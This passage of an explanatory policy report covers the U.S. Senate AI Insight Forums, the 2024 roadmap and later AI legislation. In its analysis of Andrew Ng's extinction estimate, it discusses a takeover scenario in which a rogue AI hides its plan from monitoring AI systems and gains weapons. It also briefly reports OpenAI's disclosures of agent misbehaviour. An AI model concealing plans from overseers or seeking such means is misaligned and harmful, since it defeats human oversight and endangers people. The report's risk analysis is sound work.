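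Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who runs the investment firm AI Fund, wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), he compared a large AI model to a powerful electric motor. Even a weak motor can run a dangerous medical device, he argued, so it makes more sense to regulate medical devices than horsepower. He wanted stricter rules for applications that could do serious harm or reached many users. This is a sensible way to deal with bad medical advice or unfair lending, but it does less to address Bengio and Bourgon's worry about systems that, unlike motors, pursue goals of their own.

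Ng also thought most arguments that AI could cause human extinction came down to "it could happen". He said he could not disprove them, just as he could not prove that radio waves from Earth would not lead aliens to find us and wipe us out. He added that people tend to overestimate the probability of very unlikely disasters, so averaging experts' opinions was a poor way to measure the risk. He proposed breaking each scenario into steps, estimating the probability of each step and multiplying the results.

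### Ng's estimate of one in ten million

Ng tried this method on a scenario in which AI "takes over" and causes human extinction within 100 years. Three things would have to happen:

1. One of the world's top AI systems adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity. Ng put the chance at less than 1 in 1,000.
2. Other leading AI systems fail to identify it and raise the alarm or stop it. He put this at less than 1 in 100.
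3. The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone, for example through nuclear weapons. He put this at less than 1 in 100 as well.

The calculation is then 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000 per century. At that rate, he wrote, one would expect this cause to make humans extinct in around a billion years.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The second figure must therefore be the chance that other systems fail to stop a top system that has gone rogue. That chance could be well above 1 in 100, because a system able to form such a plan might also be able to hide it, and rival systems trained in similar ways might share the same flaw. The third figure must be conditional on a top system having gone rogue and nobody having stopped it. A system that escapes notice has more time to find a weapon or to persuade people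 to use one. Ng gave reasons for thinking each step unlikely, but he did not discuss how one step might make the next more likely.

The result also depends heavily on the inputs, which are guesses. If each step has a chance of 1 in 10, the result is 1 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times Ng's figure. No data show that 1 in 10 is right either, so this does not prove that the danger is large.

The estimate also covers just one route to extinction. It leaves out others, such as people using AI to make weapons or the gradual handover of control that Bengio described. Ng acknowledged that it also leaves out rogue systems that are not among the world's best. He called the calculation hypothetical and his assumptions debatable, and asked Congress to fund agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to do the work properly. Even so, he believed the risk of this scenario was "vanishingly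 small".

To support his first figure, Ng wrote that advanced systems already knew that people wanted them to obey laws and avoid harm. Such knowledge evidently does not guarantee that a system will do what people want. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

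Ng also argued that when AI makes software flaws easier to find, defenders benefit because they can fix them. The research group Epoch AI reviewed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in exploiting flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. This result is less favourable to defenders than Ng expected, although he had warned about attackers who have better AI than their targets.

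None of this settles whether AI could cause human extinction. The incidents at OpenAI fell far short of an attempt to kill everyone, and researchers' difficulty in explaining their models is compatible with either answer.

### Present harms and biological weapons

Some guests thought the forum was focusing on the wrong threats. Janet Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society, argued in *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023) that Congress should start with documented harms, such as racial bias in medical treatment and arbitrary decisions about social benefits. She called hypothetical threats "unprovable and unfalsifiable" but did not dismiss them, and she thought the same laws would help with both kinds of harm. Compulsory testing can reveal discrimination as well as dangerous abilities, and a right to refuse or withdraw a system is useful whatever is wrong with it.

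Okezue Bell, president of the civil society group Fidutam, made a similar argument. Fidutam's *AI Insight Forum Statement* called the choice between near-term and long-term risks a false one, and claimed that solving problems such as biased predictive policing would "invariably" support AI that serves human interests. That claim is too strong, because a developer could remove the bias from a policing tool without learning anything about how to control a superhuman system. Another guest, the data scientist Renée Cummings, argued in *A Trauma-Informed Approach to Auditing Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2023) that auditors should look for the trauma that biased algorithms cause. Few people who worried about extinction would object to better audits. Congress faced a harder choice over whether to add measures such as Bourgon's chip registry, which would do little for someone wrongly denied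 benefits.

Guests presented experimental evidence for only one catastrophic danger, biological weapons. Rocco Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, had tested leading language models for their developers. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* (2023), he reported that the models often made mistakes but could give useful help, and that older versions had done significantly worse. He also described an experiment that the RAND Corporation ran with his firm's help, in which teams wrote plans for an attack. Teams with a language model did significantly better on the operational side than teams with only the internet, but not on the scientific side. Few teams took part, and Casagrande called for larger studies.

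Alexander Titus, a scientist at the University of Southern California, wanted this kind of comparison. In *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus* (2023), he wrote that he knew of no test that measured how much AI added to existing risk, so he was apparently unaware of the RAND experiment. He warned Congress that too much regulation could also lead to deaths by holding back new drugs. Ng thought that laboratory work would remain a serious obstacle for would-be attackers, much as good advice does not win anyone an Olympic medal. The RAND experiment was a paper exercise, so it could not show whether he was right. It also dealt only with help in carrying out an attack, which could kill a great many people without threatening humanity's survival.

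### Did financial interests explain the answers?

Russell said the zeros came almost entirely from guests with a financial interest, whether they worked for AI companies or invested in them. He told Miller he was "a little surprised" that the senators had invited these guests to a discussion of extreme risk.

Some of the papers fit his remark. Ng and Casado, who both worked for investment firms, called the fears overblown. In *Written Statement of Robert Playter* (2023), the chief executive of the robot maker Boston Dynamics wrote that a robot "doomsday" was implausible and that he saw no AGI on the immediate horizon. But none of the three papers gives a p(doom) of zero, and even Ng's published estimate was above zero.

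The two guests from leading AI developers acknowledged the risk. Kaplan wrote that systems available in 2023 were not an imminent concern but that more powerful ones might be. He described Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets stricter safety requirements as models become more dangerous and commits the company to pausing training if it cannot meet them. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023), OpenAI's head of preparedness urged people to take catastrophic risk "extremely seriously." His team was studying persuasion, hacking, weapons of mass destruction, and models acting on their own. OpenAI was still writing the framework that would set its safety thresholds. Both policies were voluntary, and Bourgon doubted that companies would keep such promises under financial pressure to build more capable models.

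Russell's remark is consistent with these two papers. He said that people who answered zero had a financial interest, not that everyone with a financial interest answered zero. Refuting him would take several zeros from people with nothing to gain, and the public record contains none. The papers do, however, count against his broader complaint that people's interests dictate their beliefs, unless interests can push answers up as well as down.

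Ng accused large companies of exaggerating the danger to win licensing rules that would keep out competitors, and non-profit groups of doing so to raise money. Guests told Miller that people in the room quickly rejected the theory of regulatory capture. Vijay Balasubramaniyan's company, Pindrop, sells software that detects fake voices, and his *Statement of Vijay A. Balasubramaniyan* (2023) named deepfakes as the risk from generative AI that could do the most harm. Such motives are a good reason to check the evidence for a claim, but they don't show whether the claim is wrong.

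In his *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), Schumer listed four points he thought everyone could agree on. He said that AI could do great good or great harm, and that Congress had to create and enforce guardrails against both immediate and long-term dangers. He also said that competition among open-source developers could improve safety if leading companies became more open, which is in tension with Bengio's and Russell's warnings about open models. His last point was that alignment research was "key to decreasing existential risk" and that the federal government should help it happen quickly. Bengio, Bourgon and Kaplan all supported such research in their papers. Haven accepted that it could reduce unintended behaviour, but pointed out that a system can be perfectly aligned with a developer or government that means harm.

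## What did the 2024 roadmap recommend, and what came of it?

On 15 May 2024, five months after the last forum, the four hosts published their conclusions in a 31-page policy roadmap, which contains no bill. The recommendations fill 16 pages, in eight parts that follow the subjects of the second to ninth forums. The hosts addressed most of them to Senate committees, which would have to turn them into legislation.

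The verbs in the U.S. Senate roadmap show how strongly the hosts backed each idea. The hosts "support" a few measures and encourage committees to "develop" laws on others. Often they ask committees only to "consider" a law, or to consider whether one is needed. The table gives the main request in each part of the roadmap.

| Part | Main request | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | At least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI | A definite sum, to be reached "as soon as possible" |
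| Workforce | Laws on training and retraining workers | Encourages committees to develop them |
| High-impact uses | Apply existing consumer and civil rights law to AI, and look for gaps | Firm that existing law should apply; committees should "consider" looking for gaps |
| Elections | Watermarks and records of origin for AI-made election content | Encourages committees and companies; requests no specific law |
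| Privacy and liability | A comprehensive federal privacy law; possibly new liability standards | "Supports" the privacy law; on liability, asks only whether there is a need |
| Transparency and copyright | Rules on what the public should be told about AI systems | "Consider developing legislation" |
| AI risks | Testing by companies; rules based on what a system can do | Encourages companies to test; committees should "consider" rules |
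| National security | More AI in cyber operations; a framework for export controls on powerful AI | Encourages committees to develop both |

The hosts made some specific recommendations where bills already existed. They asked Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act, which would give academic researchers access to computing power and data. They also backed one section of their own October 2023 bill, S. 3050. According to Engadget's *The US Senate and Silicon Valley reconvene*, that bill proposed rewards for people who find flaws in AI systems, a study of weaknesses in military AI, and reports on data sharing and on AI regulation in finance. Neither bill would have restricted what developers could build.

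### Where the $32 billion came from

The funding target came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which asked Congress in *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021) to double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal year 2026. This meant five doublings from a baseline of $1 billion, which implies $8 billion for 2024 and $16 billion for 2025.

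TIME reported that Rounds cited the same three yearly sums after the October 2023 forum. They add up to $56 billion, so that figure is the total of the commission's plan, not a larger request.

Press reports and Schumer's own remarks later made the figure less clear. The hosts wrote "at least $32 billion per year", but Jalonick (2024), in *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI*, reported the sum as a total for three years, which would be about a third as much per year. Schumer called it a "$32 billion surge in emergency funding" on the Senate floor, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, though the roadmap proposed emergency money to fill the gap between current spending and the yearly target. Defence would get extra money, but the hosts didn't say how much.

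The commission had wanted the money for research and development, but the hosts' list also includes election-security grants, overdue building work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and better computer systems for the bureau that enforces export controls.

Congress fell far short of the target. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, about a fifth of the commission's goal for the year and a tenth of the hosts' figure. The Atlantic Council found that federal spending on AI research had levelled out at around $3.3 billion a year over four years, so the forums had no visible effect on the total.

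### What the hosts recommended on long-term risk

The hosts mentioned "potential doomsday scenarios" in the roadmap's introduction but adopted few of the measures that the most worried guests at the eighth forum had requested.

Malo Bourgon had asked for a federal office that could license the most advanced AI development. The hosts recommended neither a licence nor a new regulator, although Congress already had a model to draw on. According to TIME, a proposal there by October 2023 would have required developers of systems like GPT-4 to obtain a licence and submit to independent audits.

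Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had wanted developers to prove a system safe before releasing it. The hosts instead encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that "cannot meet industry standards". This was voluntary, and companies could meet lenient standards without showing much. The hosts also asked committees to work out when compulsory testing would be justified, which put the burden of proof on the government rather than the developer. Even a compulsory test would demand less than Bengio and Russell wanted, because a developer can complete an evaluation without proving that a system is safe.

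Another option was a compute threshold, which applies a rule to every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Regulators can check this fairly easily, but it may miss a dangerous model that was trained efficiently. The hosts noted proposals to base rules on computing power, model size or type of use. They preferred to judge a system by what it could do, but allowed "proxy metrics" where tests could not measure this directly. A committee could therefore still adopt a compute threshold as a stopgap. Instead of Bourgon's chip registry, the hosts suggested studying whether security mechanisms could be built into advanced chips.

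The hosts asked committees to investigate the differences between open and closed models, including the options in between. They took no side in the dispute between Bengio and Martin Casado over open-source models.

The roadmap covers AGI in its section on national security. The hosts noted that AGI had no agreed definition and asked committees to define it, assess how likely and how dangerous it was, and then develop a policy. This was close to what two sceptical guests, Hodan Omaar and Andrew Ng, had wanted. But the hosts set no deadline, and the plan is useful only if the committees finish before developers build such a system.

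In its most drastic proposal, the roadmap asked committees for a way to decide when an AI system would be so dangerous in a foreign adversary's hands that the government should classify it. It suggested the Energy Department's handling of restricted nuclear information as a model. Classification could constrain a developer at least as much as a licence, although the senators proposed it to keep rivals from getting the system, not to stop people from losing control of it.

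The hosts were more definite about biological weapons. They supported funding to assess and reduce biological threats made worse by AI, and funding for safeguards against dangerous synthetic pathogens. They were vaguer about alignment research, even though Schumer had supported it at the eighth forum. The word "alignment" does not appear in the recommendations, but the hosts encouraged legislation to advance research on the risks of AI capabilities, which could include alignment research.

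### Praise, criticism and a shadow report

The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, thought the hosts had balanced the benefits of AI against its dangers. In *BPC Applauds the Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Policy in the U.S. Senate*, it welcomed the proposals on NIST, government data, worker training and privacy, and argued that consulting so many people guarded against "knee-jerk policies". It also wanted Congress to keep AI funding separate from general spending on government computers. Miller and Hendrix (2024) reported in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* that Arvind Krishna of IBM, who had opposed licensing at the first forum, promised to help carry out the roadmap.

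Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute was more favourable to the roadmap than his views on licensing might suggest. In *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap* (Tegmark, 2024), he called it a "good step in the right direction" and welcomed the hosts' recognition of the risks from AGI. He complained about the pace, however, writing that companies were racing to build more powerful systems without meaningful oversight and that the United States was already far behind Europe on regulation.

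Civil rights groups objected mostly to the roadmap's vagueness. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told Miller and Hendrix that tenant-screening software sometimes attaches another person's criminal or eviction record to an applicant with a similar name, and that these errors harm Black and Latino people most. He wanted compulsory audits, notice to the people affected, and the withdrawal of systems whose harms couldn't be fixed. In the roadmap, the hosts acknowledged only that "some have concerns" about unequal effects. They suggested that committees examine how AI affects different groups, which is far weaker than what Venzke wanted.

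Two guests from the second forum were also disappointed. Alondra Nelson thought the hosts had compromised before legislative bargaining began, and had stripped out corporate accountability and protection for basic rights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian complained that they had favoured narrow technical research although many guests had asked for broader work on AI and society. He also faulted them for not building on the Biden administration's work, including its October 2023 executive order on AI.

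On 20 May, a coalition of the Electronic Privacy Information Center and 52 other organisations and advocates published an alternative to the roadmap (EPIC, 2024). The shadow report, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (Friends of the Earth, 2024), groups 206 resources under eleven headings, from racial justice to climate change, and demands enforceable laws on each. The coalition declined to analyse the roadmap in depth because it thought it "futile to engage" with the product of a process that had favoured companies.

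That decision weakened its criticism. The coalition wrote that the hosts had entirely left out AI's effects on the environment, but the hosts had asked for data on the energy use of data centres and for action on rising demand. Their concern was cost and competition with China, so the coalition could fairly have said that they ignored the climate. It also accused them of failing to commit to any regulatory guardrails, yet they supported a privacy law that would address data minimisation (collecting no more personal information than necessary), which the coalition had also demanded. The coalition was right, however, that the hosts had committed to a sum of money for AI and to very few binding rules.

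Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which helped write the shadow report, went further and called the forums "a stalling tactic". They argued that a closed process had absorbed the momentum for regulation while time to pass a law ran out. The coalition's clearest example of Schumer blocking a bill was antitrust legislation in 2022, before the forums existed. The coalition identified no AI bill he held back in 2023 that had enough votes to pass. The forums may still have caused delay, since Schumer set the Senate's agenda and held no vote on a major AI law while they were under way.

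On what came next, Schumer said that "it's the committees that do the legislating". The Senate normally works this way, but that does not explain why the four senators endorsed particular bills on research while leaving most questions about regulation open. A more likely explanation is that the two Democrats and two Republicans could agree on research but not on regulation. They told Jalonick that they had sometimes disagreed on the best way forward.

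### What Congress passed in 2024

Schumer had lowered his aims by the time the roadmap appeared. In October 2023 he was still talking about comprehensive legislation. In May 2024 he told reporters that he would pursue individual bills as they gained support, according to Axios' *Bipartisan Senate group releases sweeping AI report* (2024). A week before the roadmap's publication, Young was asked at a conference whether Congress would pass a big AI bill. He replied, "Not in the really near term" (The Washington Times, 2024).

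On the day the hosts published the roadmap, the Senate Rules Committee voted on three election bills. One would ban deceptive AI content meant to influence federal elections, another would require disclaimers on political advertisements made with AI, and the third would create voluntary guidelines for election offices. Schumer called them among the Senate's "highest priorities" for the year, but none became law.

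Schumer also met the committee chairs and urged them to send AI bills to the full Senate, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*. Two months after the roadmap's publication, he announced that the Commerce and Homeland Security committees had considered AI legislation the previous day. He presented this as progress since the roadmap in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Commending Efforts*. His claim is the most direct link between the forums and work on legislation, but he had an interest in making it, and senators had introduced some AI bills, including the CREATE AI Act, before the roadmap.

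The 118th Congress ended in January 2025 without passing the CREATE AI Act or a comprehensive privacy law. One idea from S. 3050 did become law when the annual defence act of December 2023 required the Pentagon to set up a reward programme for finding flaws in AI models. The roadmap cannot have caused this, because the act became law five months before the roadmap came out.

### After the Senate changed hands

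Republicans won a Senate majority in the November 2024 elections, and in January 2025 John Thune of South Dakota replaced Schumer as majority leader. Schumer lost control of the Senate's schedule, although Rounds and Young were now in the majority. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. This lent some support to Venkatasubramanian's complaint, because a president cannot revoke a law by order.

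In the EqualAI podcast *Senator Mike Rounds (R-SD): Sen. Rounds' 2025 Message*, Rounds discussed his priorities for legislation and what he had learned from the forums.

Congress passed one law that matches a suggestion in the roadmap. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. In May 2024, the hosts had supported "consideration" of legislation on this problem. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the bill the following month. Klobuchar had attended at least two of the forums, according to Miller's lists. The timing and her attendance make some influence possible but do not show that the forums prompted the bill.

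On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from a budget bill that would have pressed states to suspend their regulation of AI. All four hosts voted with the majority. The roadmap does not recommend whether federal law should override state AI laws, so it does not explain their votes.

By 2026 the executive branch was moving faster than Congress. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of one of its own models at the government's request. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October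 2026) argued that the result was licensing in practice.

In 2024, the hosts had asked committees to decide whether and when export controls should apply to powerful AI systems, and when the government should require testing before release. The administration was now deciding both questions case by case. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not disclose how the framework worked. The policy addresses problems the hosts had identified, but there is no sign that officials took it from the roadmap.

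In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill had not become law by early December 2026. It resembles the international moratorium that Bourgon proposed and the hosts did not take up, but the resemblance doesn't show that the bill came from the forums.
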